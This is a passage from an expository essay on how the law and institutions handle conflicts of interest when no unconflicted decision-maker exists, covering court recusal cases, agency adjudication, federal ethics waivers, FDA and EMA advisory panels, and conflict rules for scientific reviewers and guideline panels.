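Even when the rule of necessity applies, it may not justify everything a conflicted person could do. In *Laws v Australian Broadcasting Tribunal* (1990), Justice William Deane of the High Court of Australia wrote that the rule applies only as far as necessity justifies. John Laws, a radio presenter, had criticised government spending on Aboriginal welfare, and listeners and officials complained to the tribunal that regulated broadcasting. Laws later argued that its members could not judge him impartially.

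A California case shows how little a judge with a conflict may need to do. In 1979, a justice of the state's supreme court challenged an order to testify before a commission investigating misconduct on the court. All the justices disqualified themselves. The chief justice then picked appeals judges to hear the case, and somebody objected that she had a conflict in choosing them too. The replacement court held that necessity allowed her to make the assignment. Once she had appointed the judges, she did not need to take part in deciding the case. Connecticut handled a similar dispute better in 2007, when the most senior appeals judge without a conflict chose the replacements.

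California has a more detailed rule for local officials. The state's Political Reform Act normally bars officials from decisions in which they have a financial interest. It makes an exception when their participation is "legally required" for the decision to be made. Regulations of the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces the act, keep the exception narrow:

- An official may use it only if nobody else can lawfully make the decision.
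- The official must publicly describe the financial interest, and either the official or the agency must explain why there is no alternative.
- Only as many conflicted officials may take part as the decision requires. The agency may choose them by lot, and those it draws stay until the matter is over or they are no longer needed.
- A conflicted official may not vote merely to break a tie.

Suppose a council has seven members and a quorum of four, and five members own property that a rezoning plan would make more valuable. The two members without a conflict are too few for a quorum, so the council draws two of the five by lot, and the other three do not take part.

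Four people then vote. If the motion needs a majority of them, it needs three votes, so the two conflicted members cannot pass it unless at least one unconflicted colleague agrees. Had all five conflicted members voted, they could have passed it by themselves. If the four split evenly, the motion fails. The council may not draw a third name to break the tie, because a tie is a lawful result and nobody else's participation is necessary.

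If only three of the seven members had a conflict, the council could not use the exception, because the other four would be enough for a quorum. If one of those four were on holiday, the council would have to wait for that member to return.

Drawing lots can select the member with the most at stake. If one of the five owns the land that the council wants to rezone, and the other four just live nearby, the landowner still has a 40% chance of being one of the two drawn. Choosing the two members with the smallest stakes would avoid this, but whoever compared the stakes could favor members likely to vote as that person wished, which a random draw prevents.

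If the Supreme Court had California's rule, it would have drawn one of the four conflicted justices in *Vetter* and heard the case with six. But there is good reason to treat the two bodies differently, because an appeals court has usually already given the parties a reasoned decision before a case reaches the Supreme Court, whereas nobody may have considered a proposal at all if a council cannot act on it.

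### Shared stakes, personal stakes and the Constitution

In *Will*, each justice had the same interest in judicial pay as every possible replacement. The Supreme Court treated a personal stake differently in *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Lavoie* (1986). An Alabama justice had written his court's opinion and cast the deciding vote to uphold punitive damages against an insurer for refusing a claim in bad faith. At the time, he was the lead plaintiff in a similar lawsuit that the ruling could help. The Supreme Court held that he had acted as a judge in his own case.

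The insurer argued that the Alabama justice's colleagues also had a conflict, because they might belong to the large group of state employees on whose behalf he was suing. The Supreme Court held that his own lawsuit barred him from the case, but it did not bar his colleagues. Their possible benefit was slight, speculative and widely shared, and if it counted, it might disqualify every judge in the state. The Court suggested that the rule of necessity could then allow all of them to sit.

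A shared stake is easier to excuse than a personal one because any replacement would have it too, so recusal would achieve nothing. When the stake is personal, another judge can usually take the case. A shared stake is still as tempting as a personal one, since a pay rise is worth the same to a judge whether or not her colleagues also get one.

The Alabama justice lost under the Due Process Clause of the Constitution, which entitles people to a fair tribunal. The Court has developed this minimum standard in a series of cases, and a party can show a violation without proving that the judge was biased.

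In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a mayor received $12 for convicting a man whom he fined $100. The Court asked whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict without enough proof. It did not matter whether this mayor had given in to it.

*Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) extended the principle to election spending. Massey, a coal company, had lost a $50 million verdict in West Virginia. Before the appeal reached the state's supreme court, the company's chief executive spent about $3 million supporting a candidate for that court, $1 million more than both candidates' campaign committees spent together (Abramson). The candidate won, refused to withdraw from Massey's appeal and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the size and timing of the spending made the risk of bias too great. Chief Justice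 John Roberts objected in dissent that the decision gave lower courts no clear line. So far they have mostly limited *Caperton* to its extreme facts.

In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that judges may not hear a case if, as prosecutors, they were significantly and personally involved in a critical decision about it. As Philadelphia's district attorney, Ronald Castille had authorised his office to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, he was chief justice of the court that reinstated Williams's death sentence. That decision was unanimous, so Castille's vote had not been decisive, but the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing because he may have persuaded his colleagues in private.

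These decisions set a minimum, and state codes of conduct are usually stricter. The decisions leave open whether the Constitution would allow a judge with a stake like the mayor's to sit if nobody else could. Massey's appeal did not raise that problem, because trial judges had replaced two other justices who withdrew. Pennsylvania's supreme court could have decided without Castille. *Will* and *Lavoie* suggest that necessity can excuse a shared financial stake, but neither shows that it would excuse a mayor who earned money from each conviction.

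### Actual bias and substantial injustice

The rule of necessity excuses a risk of bias, but not a judge who has already made up her mind. If people are entitled to have a court hear their claims, as the Supreme Court argued in *Will*, a judge who will not listen gives them very little of that. The New York committee's condition reflects this, although it relied on the judge's own opinion of her impartiality. Thompson's point that people do not always know their own motives applies to judges too.

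The European Court of Human Rights separates the two issues more formally. It uses one test for a judge's personal convictions and behaviour, and another for circumstances that might justify an outsider's doubts. It presumes that judges are personally impartial until somebody proves otherwise. A.K. failed to prove prejudice, and won only because of the circumstances. The court's remarks on small countries concerned how strictly to treat challenges, and do not suggest that a shortage of judges would excuse proven hostility.

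American courts have come close to the same position. In *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (1971), a defendant repeatedly insulted the trial judge, who afterwards convicted him of contempt. The Supreme Court held that another judge should have heard those charges, because nobody "so cruelly slandered" was likely to stay calm and detached. But another judge was available, so the case did not test necessity. A Missouri appeals court wrote in 1988 that "a biased judge is better than no judge at all." Taken literally, that would remove the limit on actual bias. It is more plausible as a blunt description of cases like *Will*, where the judges had an interest but nobody had shown that it affected them.

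Deane's other limit in *Laws* was that necessity should not apply where it would cause "substantial injustice." He reasoned that neither Parliament nor the common law could have intended the rule to produce such a result. Under this limit, a court has to consider what happens if nobody decides. Suppose a licensing board is the only body that can revoke a doctor's licence, all its members are suing her personally, and the complaint is about late paperwork. Leaving the complaint undecided would do the public very little harm, and a biased decision could end her career. If the complaint were instead that she is injuring patients, refusing to decide would be much harder to defend.

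This limit goes some way towards Vermeule's view that some cases should perhaps go unheard, without requiring judges to refuse every case in which they share an interest. It has less authority behind it than the search for a substitute, because it rests on one judge's opinion and "substantial" is vague. But it addresses an injustice that the other limits can miss, since a board might have no substitute, use the fewest possible members and still ruin somebody.

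### The limits as an ordered test

The limits work best in sequence, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. The sequence below combines American, European and Australian law, and no single jurisdiction applies all of it.

| Step | Question | What follows | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can an unconflicted person or body decide, including one appointed for this case? | If yes, they decide. | US federal and state courts, California's rule for local officials, the European Court of Human Rights |
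| 2 | Does the law already provide a result if too few people can act, or if they tie? | If yes, that result stands. | The US Supreme Court's quorum statute, California's ban on tie-breaking |
| 3 | Is there proof that a conflicted person is actually biased? | If yes, that person may not decide. | New York's ethics committee and the European Court's test of personal prejudice, though neither had to apply it where nobody else could decide |
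| 4 | Is the stake personal, or does every possible decision-maker share it? | A shared stake is easier to excuse. A serious personal one may violate the Constitution. | US federal law, in *Will*, *Lavoie* and the due process cases |
| 5 | Would a conflicted decision cause substantial injustice? | If yes, the matter goes undecided. | Australia, in Deane's opinion |
| 6 | How little can conflicted people do? | They disclose their stakes, and only the minimum number take part. | California's rule for local officials, and Deane's opinion on the general principle |

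American appeals courts recognize an exception to step 1. They need not bring in outside judges for a litigant who has sued every local judge indiscriminately. The European Court would first ask how specific the accusations were.

*Vetter* stops at step 2, because the quorum statute required the Court to affirm. *Will* passes that step, because automatic affirmance does not apply to direct appeals and the only alternative was to send the case to other judges with the same interest. Nobody had shown that the justices were biased, every federal judge shared their stake, and refusing to decide would have denied the government its appeal. The last step is the hardest for *Will*, because eight justices took part when six would have made a quorum. Leaving two out would have made little difference, since all eight had the same stake. The minimum-number rule therefore matters most for bodies like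 the council, where some members have no conflict.

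## What do regulators do when their officials or advisers are conflicted?

Regulators can rarely borrow a replacement for a conflicted official the way a court can borrow a judge. A legislature usually gives one agency the power to decide a type of case, and the people who run it tend to know the industry because they have worked in it or studied it for years. If all of them have a conflict, no other agency can take over. American law is fairly tolerant of officials who have already formed an opinion on a case, but much stricter about those who could profit from it.

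### Agencies that investigate and judge the same case

In the 1930s, American cement companies quoted identical prices to almost every buyer in a given place. Under a shared formula, each company had to quote a delivered price equal to the lowest available sum of any mill's base price and the rail freight from that mill. In 1937, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, opened a case against the industry's trade association and its 74 member companies. The FTC brought the complaint and would also decide it.

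Marquette, a cement company, asked the entire Federal Trade Commission to step aside from a pricing case a year after the last witness testified. It did so because the Commission's members had told Congress and the President, long before the case began, that the pricing system amounted to illegal price-fixing. The commissioners refused. When Marquette appealed, the Seventh Circuit noted in *Marquette Cement Mfg. Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1945) that no earlier case had decided whether bias could disqualify a whole agency. The court sided with the Commission, as did the Supreme Court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cement Institute* (1948).

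The justices assumed that every commissioner believed the system was illegal, but said that holding an opinion did not mean having a closed mind. The companies had been free to change the commissioners' minds with evidence, cross-examination and argument, in hearings that produced about 49,000 pages of testimony. The justices added that Congress had provided no substitute commissioners and had authorised no other agency to issue orders against unfair trade practices. If Marquette was right, the Commission had made the industry immune from such orders by writing the reports that Congress required. Commissioners would also have to withdraw from any later case on the same subject, which would make their experience a disadvantage.

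This is the reasoning of the rule of necessity, although the justices did not use the phrase. The Commission was necessary for only part of the case, because a judge could have dealt with much of it under the main antitrust law, the Sherman Act. Marquette argued that the Justice Department could enforce that law against the same conduct, and the Attorney General had sued the cement industry in a Denver court. But the FTC's statute also covers practices that fall short of a Sherman Act violation, and no other body could judge those.

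Necessity does not justify letting a disqualified commissioner take part when the other commissioners can decide the case. In the 1960s, an appeals court found that a speech by the FTC's chairman showed he had already partly decided a pending case against Texaco. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco, Inc.* (1965), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Commission to continue without him.

The leading decision on agencies that both investigate and judge arose when Wisconsin's medical licensing board, made up of practising physicians, investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. The board looked into whether he had practised under a false name, let an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic and split fees. It held a closed hearing, where Larkin's lawyer could be present but could not cross-examine witnesses. It then scheduled a second hearing for the same members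 to decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal trial court stopped the second hearing because the board would have been ruling on charges from its own investigation.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). The Court presumed that officials who judge cases are honest, so Larkin had to show that combining the two jobs creates an intolerable risk of bias "under a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". It compared the board to a judge who signs an arrest warrant and later tries the suspect. Signing the warrant requires only probable cause, so it does not commit the judge to a conviction. By contrast, the Court thought experience had shown that the risk of bias was too high when the decision-maker has money at stake or has suffered personal abuse from one of the parties.

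In most federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide it, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The Act exempts the members who head the agency, presumably because they must both approve charges and make the final decision, and nobody above them could do either.

The Wisconsin board nevertheless separated investigating from judging. After the trial court's ruling, it began giving each investigation to one member and keeping the others out of it. The board lost one vote per case, but the change removed most of the objection. *Withrow* did not require the change, because the Constitution sets only a minimum.

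The Court's 2016 ruling in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* has since raised some doubt about *Withrow*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* (2018) argues that *Williams* raises a substantial question about agencies even though it never mentions them. If a judge may not hear a case because of a decision he once made in it as a prosecutor, it is hard to see why a commissioner may vote to accuse a company and then vote on whether it is guilty. The best answer is probably the practical one that the Pennsylvania court could have managed without one justice, but often all of an agency's commissioners have approved the complaint, and disqualifying them all would recreate the problem in *Cement Institute*.

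### Boards run by competitors

Licensing boards are a harder case because their members often compete with the people they regulate. Every member of Alabama's optometry board was an optometrist in private practice and belonged to a professional association that admitted only independent practitioners. In 1965 the association accused several optometrists of unprofessional conduct because they worked for a company, Lee Optical. The board could revoke their licences.

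In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed with a trial court that a financial interest disqualified Alabama's optometry board. Optometrists who worked for companies made up about half of the profession in the state, and the board's members could expect more patients if the board drove them out. The trial court had applied the test from *Tumey*, so those optometrists did not have to prove actual bias.

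The court cases leave open whether necessity can excuse a personal financial stake, though *Gibson* comes close to addressing it. The board was the body the law had put in charge of licences, and all of its members had the same stake, yet the board was still disqualified. But the case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alabama's highest court had ruled before the appeal reached the Supreme Court that optometrists could work for companies after all. The justices therefore sent the case back for reconsideration, and nobody had to decide what would happen if the charges were serious and only competitors could hear them.

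States may still fill their boards with practitioners. A few years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the membership rules of the Texas optometry board as a reasonable way to find people who would administer the law faithfully. The optometrist who had challenged the rules was entitled to a fair hearing if the board ever tried to discipline him, but it had not. A lawsuit over conflicts on a board therefore usually has to wait until the board takes up a particular case.

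North Carolina's dental board acted without holding such a case. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, and no public official could remove them. Dentists started whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, people without dental licences were offering the service for less, and dentists complained to the board. Most complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

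According to the opinion on FindLaw, eight of the ten people who served on the board in this period had earned substantial fees from whitening. A dentist led the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer representative took part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers or their suppliers to stop, many with a warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not specify that whitening was dentistry. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed, or gone to court, but it did neither. The newcomers left the market.

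The FTC charged North Carolina's dental board with unfair competition. The board replied that it was a state agency and that states are immune from federal antitrust law when they regulate. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active competitors in the market it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of each anticompetitive decision, have the power to veto or change it, and actually decide whether to let it stand. The supervisor must not compete in that market.

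The majority was careful not to accuse the dentists of bad faith. It wrote that professional standards and private motives can blend in ways that even the people involved find hard to detect. Thompson similarly argues that a conflict rule should not depend on judging people's motives. Three justices dissented. Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine* quotes one of them, Justice Alito, as writing that the dental board "is a state agency; and that is the end of the matter." North Carolina warned that the ruling would discourage professionals from serving. The majority answered that states could pay board members' legal costs, or could keep the immunity by supervising their boards.

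Supervision lets a state keep practitioners on the board while someone who doesn't share their stake checks its decisions. If the dentists on the dental board had recused themselves, only a hygienist and a consumer representative would have remained. But supervision works only if the supervisor can understand the decision. An official who knows nothing about dentistry could see that a complaint was about prices, but might have to accept the board's word on whether a bleaching agent damages gums.

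### Permission to take part

Congress has written an explicit procedure for letting conflicted federal officials take part in a matter. The U.S. Code's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) otherwise makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer or a company with which the employee is discussing a job. Giving advice counts as participating, so officials cannot avoid the ban by leaving the final decision to somebody else. The ban applies in every policy field, including AI.

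The law provides two kinds of waiver that can exempt an individual official from the ban. Section 208(b)(1) covers any employee. Section 208(b)(3) covers only federal advisory committee members who are special government employees, a category that includes outside experts who serve part-time.

| | Section 208(b)(1) | Section 208(b)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive it | Any covered employee | A special government employee on a federal advisory committee |
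| Who grants it | The official responsible for appointing the employee | The official responsible for appointing the expert |
| What the official reviews | The employee's full disclosure of the interest and the matter | The expert's financial disclosure report |
| Test | The interest is not so substantial that it is likely to affect the integrity of the employee's services | The need for the expert's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest |
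| Publication | On request | On request |

Suppose an engineer owns $20,000 of shares in a company whose product a committee is about to review. Under (b)(1), the official decides whether $20,000 is enough to matter, considering the engineer's other assets and how much discretion the job involves. Under (b)(3), the official can grant the waiver even if the stake is large enough to matter, provided the committee needs the engineer badly enough.

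The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C—Individual Waivers* lists what officials may consider when deciding whether to grant a waiver. For committee experts, the list includes how unusual the person's qualifications are, how hard it would be to find a similarly qualified person without the conflict, the dollar value of the stake, and whether the committee's work would affect that stake in particular. For ordinary employees, statements about the employee's good character are not a basis for a waiver. Both kinds of waiver must be in writing before the person does any work on the matter, and should describe any limits on what the person may do.

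Section 208(b)(3) resembles the rule of necessity but is easier to satisfy. An agency only has to find that its need for the expert outweighs the risk from the conflict, and the difficulty of finding a replacement is just one factor it may consider. However, the expert only gives advice, which the agency can reject.

The official who grants the waiver is also responsible for the appointment. That official may have spent months recruiting the expert and would have to start again after a refusal, which is a reason to say yes. Two checks limit this. The official must consult the Office of Government Ethics, the federal body that interprets the rules, "when practicable", and must send it a copy of every waiver. The agency must also give a copy to anyone who asks, although it may withhold information exempt from public-records law. Disclosure on request is a weak check, because an outsider has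 to suspect that a waiver exists before asking for it. A stronger 1989 version of the law required the ethics office to make all the waivers available itself, but Congress replaced it the following year.

### Advisers on medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on committees of outside experts for advice on whether to approve drugs and medical devices. The agency usually follows their votes but does not have to. Many of the specialists it wants have worked for the companies that make the products, for the same reason that the *New England Journal of Medicine* struggled to find authors without industry ties.

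In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress ordered the agency to grant waivers at a lower rate each year for five years, until the rate was 25% below its 2007 level. A cap forces an agency to search harder for substitutes, which officials may not do if they can simply sign another waiver. But the cap doesn't adjust for the number of experts available, which may be hundreds for a common disease but only a handful for a rare one, all of whom worked on the only trial. Critics also complained that the restrictions left committees short of expertise.

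Congress removed the cap in 2012. The FDA now applies the two general tests in section 208, but it has to publish more than other agencies. It must normally post each committee waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting, with the size and type of the interest and its reasons for letting the expert take part. Anyone who thinks a better substitute exists can name one before the committee votes.

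In April 2025, the FDA also announced that it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as members of its committees wherever the law allowed. This affected the committees' industry representatives, who generally have no vote. Company employees can still attend and speak like other members of the public. Because everyone knew whom the industry representatives worked for, their advice was easier to discount than that of a professor with an undisclosed consulting contract, though supporters of the change could say that membership gives a company influence even without a vote.

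The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, grades interests instead of granting waivers one at a time. It treats working or consulting for a drug company, or owning its shares, as a direct interest. Running a company's clinical trial, or working at an institution that receives its money, is an indirect interest. The restrictions depend on the grade, how recent the interest is and the expert's proposed role, and they are stricter for a committee chair than for an ordinary adviser. An expert whose interests rule out membership can sometimes appear as an expert witness.

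A graded system can still allow a conflict that a court finds unacceptable. The French company D and A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and the European Commission refused after a negative opinion from the EMA's scientific committee. During the review, the agency had consulted a specially assembled panel that included an expert who had worked on a rival product. The agency's policy allowed this. In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal in *D and A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, holding that the expert's role was incompatible with the duty of impartiality and that the committee should have consulted its standing group of psychiatric specialists.

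As in *A.K. v. Liechtenstein*, the company did not have to prove actual bias. It also did not matter that the panel only gave advice. The ruling makes it harder to find panel members in some fields, since the people who understand a new kind of treatment best are often developing one of their own. But in this case the agency could have asked a standing group, so not every expert had a conflict. The EMA later revised its policy.

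### Using conflict rules to change who decides

Whoever defines a conflict of interest influences who can serve. In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people who depend on an agency for money cannot give it independent advice. The concern is reasonable on its face, because a scientist who hopes for another grant may not want to annoy the officials who award it, and may also gain if the agency decides that a pollutant needs more study.

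Opponents pointed out that the policy did not similarly ban scientists who worked for the industries the EPA regulates, so it removed many university researchers and left more room for industry experts. They also argued that the agency awards grants through competitive scientific review, and that holding a grant does not give a scientist a stake in any particular regulation. If grants did make scientists loyal to the EPA, those scientists should have leaned towards what its leadership under Pruitt wanted in 2017, which was less regulation.

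Two federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, the appeals court in Washington held that the EPA had failed to explain why it was abandoning its long-standing view that grant holders could serve. A trial court in New York had already ruled against the agency on similar grounds. The EPA then gave up the policy. Neither court held that a grant can never create a conflict, so a later administrator could try again with better reasons, but would have to explain why agency money is more worrying than industry money.

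A larger dispute began on 9 June 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The committee recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. Kennedy said that persistent conflicts of interest had turned it into a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only a clean sweep would restore public trust. Within days he named eight new members.

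The committee's history gives his complaint some support. In a 2025 *JAMA* article, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that about 43% of its members reported a conflict in 2000, and somebody who remembered that period could reasonably distrust the committee. But they also found that the share had fallen to 5% by 2024. Members with a conflict also had to declare it and abstain from the votes it affected, so the committee already had a way to deal with individual members' conflicts. Members report their own interests and may leave things out, which would be a reason to audit the disclosures, and an audit would have identified which members to remove.

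Kennedy's defenders can answer that trust depends on the whole committee, and that a member without shares or consulting fees may still be too close to colleagues who have them. The Supreme Court worried about the same kind of influence in *Williams*. But that argument would have required the new members to have demonstrably fewer conflicts than the old ones, whose 5% rate left little room for improvement.

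Kennedy's other stated reason was that the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028 if the members had stayed. A new government may well be entitled to choose its own advisers, but this reason would have applied even if none of the 17 had ever had a conflict.

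## How do scientific bodies pick reviewers when most experts have ties?

Journals, research funders and expert committees can recruit from many countries, so they should find substitutes more easily than a government agency can for its own leaders. In a narrow field, though, the people who know a question best are usually those who ran the main studies, their collaborators and rivals, and consultants to the companies involved, and they are hard to replace. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* points out that researchers who ran a study have unusual insight into its design and the decisions they made along the way.

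Scientific bodies try to use the knowledge of experts who have ties without letting them draw the conclusions. They disagree about how early these experts must step aside, and about whether a firm published opinion counts as a conflict as money does.

### Papers and grant applications

A journal editor needs only a few reviewers for each paper and can look for them anywhere. Editors usually ask reviewers to declare financial interests and ties to the authors, then decide whether these matter. Large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS must match thousands of papers with reviewers in a few weeks, so software does much of the screening. It checks where authors and reviewers work and whom they have recently published with, and blocks a match if either overlaps, but it cannot detect that a reviewer is about to publish the same idea.

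The US National Institutes of Health, or NIH, funds medical research and asks panels of outside scientists to score the applications. A scientist may not join a panel at all if she has a major role in one of its applications or would gain money directly from it. She may join, but must leave the room while the others discuss a particular application, if for example:

- she works at the same institution as someone with a major role in it;
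- she has collaborated with such a person in the past three years, or was their adviser or trainee in the past ten;
- she wrote a letter supporting the application;
- she has an indirect financial interest of more than $10,000.

Suppose a panel has 60 applications, and one of its reviewers recently wrote a research paper with one of the applicants. She scores only the other 59, but they compete with her co-author's application for the same money, so she could still help him by marking them down. The National Science Foundation, a large US funder, has adopted a stricter rule for conflicts that arise from a reviewer's institution. According to Blackwell, writing for the website Academic Jobs, since 3 August 2026 a reviewer with such a conflict over any proposal may not serve on the panel judging it. This removes the temptation to mark down competing proposals, but the foundation will probably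 lose many reviewers from big universities, which submit the most proposals.

Many NIH panels keep the same members for several meetings, and those members apply for grants too. The NIH sends a member's application to a different panel so her colleagues do not have to score it. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) announced that one such panel, with "Member Conflict" in its name, would review applications on HIV and related illnesses in April 2026.

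The NIH does not generally treat working in the same scientific area as a conflict. If it did, it would struggle to find competent reviewers. However, a study of its panels found that reviewers both favour work close to their own and understand it better.

### "Unavoidable" conflicts at the National Academies

The US National Academies advise the government through committees of volunteers. The Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) bars anyone with a financial conflict from joining a committee that writes conclusions or recommendations. A person has a conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect their finances, or those of a spouse, partner or dependent child. A current job, paid consulting work or a board seat at an affected organisation also counts, but a shareholding worth less than $15,000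 does not. Someone who left an affected company last year and kept no shares has no conflict under this policy, though the Academies must disclose past jobs of this kind for five years.

The Academies may appoint someone with a conflict only if it is "unavoidable", meaning they could find no one else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict. They must then disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and include it in the committee's report. This exception has a basis in federal disclosure requirements from 1997, which the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reproduces in its teaching materials. The federal requirements also make the Academies publish the names of committee members and let the public comment on them, so an outsider can suggest a substitute.

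The Academies used the exception twice on a committee that reviewed the evidence on greenhouse gases and the US climate. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) discloses that Arthur Lee held Chevron stock and had received travel expenses from the company for mentoring its employees. John Wall owned stock in Chevron, Shell and the engine maker Cummins. The Academies decided that the committee needed someone with recent experience of setting energy policy inside an oil and gas company, and someone who had developed emissions policy in the car industry. They said they could find nobody with equivalent experience and no conflict.

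A committee on emissions would understandably want to hear from both industries, but it is less clear why these two men had to keep their shares, since selling them would have removed most of the conflict. In their published explanation, the Academies did not discuss this, say how many other people they had considered, or explain why the two could not have testified to the committee instead of joining it.

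The National Academies decide what expertise a committee requires, and a narrow enough requirement can make a conflict unavoidable. For a study of Manufacturing USA, a network of publicly supported research institutes, they wanted a member with current experience of working directly with those institutes. They appointed Carroll Thomas, who chaired one institute's board and sat on another's, and Thomas Kurfess, who held senior positions at several. *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) discloses both conflicts. Almost anybody who met the requirement would have had a stake in the programme. A former institute director might have known nearly as much, but would not have met the requirement for current experience.

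The National Academies declared the conflicts of three members of a drug development committee unavoidable. One of them, Edith Perez, was then chief medical officer of a company developing cancer treatments. *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) explains each appointment with the same sentence, which says that the Academies could not find an equivalent person. They also used that sentence for the climate and manufacturing committees. Readers cannot tell from this standard wording whether the search was thorough or careless.

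These disclosures are still better than none. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University and Tim Schwab of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch analysed a May 2016 Academies report on genetically engineered crops and reported that at least six of the panel's 20 members had conflicts. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the Academies at first rejected the analysis as unfair, but a month later planned a review of their policy. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, accepts that some exceptions are necessary, but wants the Academies to justify each one publicly and disclose enough that readers need not investigate the members themselves.

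### Panels that write clinical guidelines

Doctors use clinical guidelines to decide how to treat patients, so a company can gain or lose a great deal from one recommendation. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, now part of the National Academies, set standards for the panels that write guidelines. Under those standards, members with conflicts should be a minority, and the chair should have none. The American Society of Clinical Oncology has a similar policy. Most members of the panel for its guideline *Secondary Prevention of Cervical Cancer* disclosed no relationship that counted as a conflict.

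Limiting conflicted members to a minority does not stop them from deciding close questions. If seven of a panel's 15 members have a conflict and they all agree, they need only one more vote for a majority. Under the 2015 principles of the Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that produce guidelines, experts with conflicts may join the discussion of particular topics, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the content or strength of a recommendation.

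Many panels did not follow even the simpler standards at first. American Medical News (2012) reported on a study in which only 30% of guidelines explained how the organisers had chosen the panel, and fewer than half gave information about members' financial conflicts.

The American College of Chest Physicians had by then tried a more ambitious scheme for the ninth edition of its guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. It rejected 13 of 150 nominees because their financial conflicts were too great. A methodologist (a specialist in judging medical evidence) with no conflicts led each of the 14 chapters that made recommendations, and a leading expert on the subject served as deputy. Experts with conflicts could help prepare, summarise and interpret the evidence, but could not join the final discussion of a recommendation or vote on it.

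The college applied the same restrictions to intellectual conflicts, which it defined as academic work that might attach someone to a particular point of view. These included doing research directly related to a recommendation or holding a grant for such research.

### What happened when the chest physicians tried it

Ignacio Neumann, then a doctoral student at McMaster University, and colleagues published two papers on the scheme in 2013. For one, an interviewer spoke to eight methodologists and seven of the leading experts. Twelve of the fifteen said panels had followed the restrictions only loosely. One methodologist admitted his panel kept revising recommendations "more or less until everybody was happy". Discussion of the evidence merged with discussion of what to recommend, so there was often no clear moment when an expert should have left.

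For the other paper, Neumann and his colleagues studied a conference in Atlanta in February 2011. The panels had agreed on most of the 628 recommendations, and the attendees voted on the nine remaining disputes. The organisers repeatedly told people not to vote where they had a conflict, but the voting was anonymous. Afterwards, the researchers asked all 67 attendees how they had voted or why they had not, and everyone replied. The researchers also searched about 1,400 of the attendees' publications for conflicts.

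The researchers found attendees with conflicts of interest in eight of the nine votes. In seven of those eight, between 5% and 33% of the people with a conflict abstained because of it. In one vote on how to prevent clots after orthopaedic surgery, only one of 19 did. The figures are uncertain because they depend partly on people's memories and some of the conflicts may have been too old to count. Counts from the voting equipment suggested somewhat better compliance, but still below half wherever the researchers could estimate it.

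The exception was a vote on specialised clinics for patients taking anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots), in which all 14 people with a conflict abstained. During that discussion, one attendee called out to a speaker, "You are conflicted." The remark may have embarrassed people into abstaining when instructions had not been enough. The researchers may also have missed some conflicts, because no drug or device company was obviously involved.

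The researchers tested whether the forbidden votes mattered by assuming the worst case, in which all of them went to the winning side. Without those votes, the result would have stood in six of the eight disputes and could have changed in the other two. In the orthopaedic vote, heparin injections beat a combination of aspirin and a compression device by nine votes out of 49, or about 29 to 20. If all 18 voters with a conflict chose heparin, the unconflicted voters preferred the alternative by 20 to 11.

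Nobody knows how those 18 people voted. Four had ties to the maker of aspirin, five to makers of heparin and nine to both. In the other close dispute, the conference preferred older drugs such as warfarin to heparin for treating clots, although nine of the 15 conflicted voters had ties only to heparin makers.

The new edition was more cautious than the old one. Strong recommendations, which are meant to suit almost every patient, fell from 64% of the total to 33%. Some participants thought the conflict rules had helped. But the college had also started applying GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, more strictly, and nobody can separate the two effects. Since the experts often stayed in the discussion and voted anyway, the methodologists' leadership probably had more effect than the restrictions.

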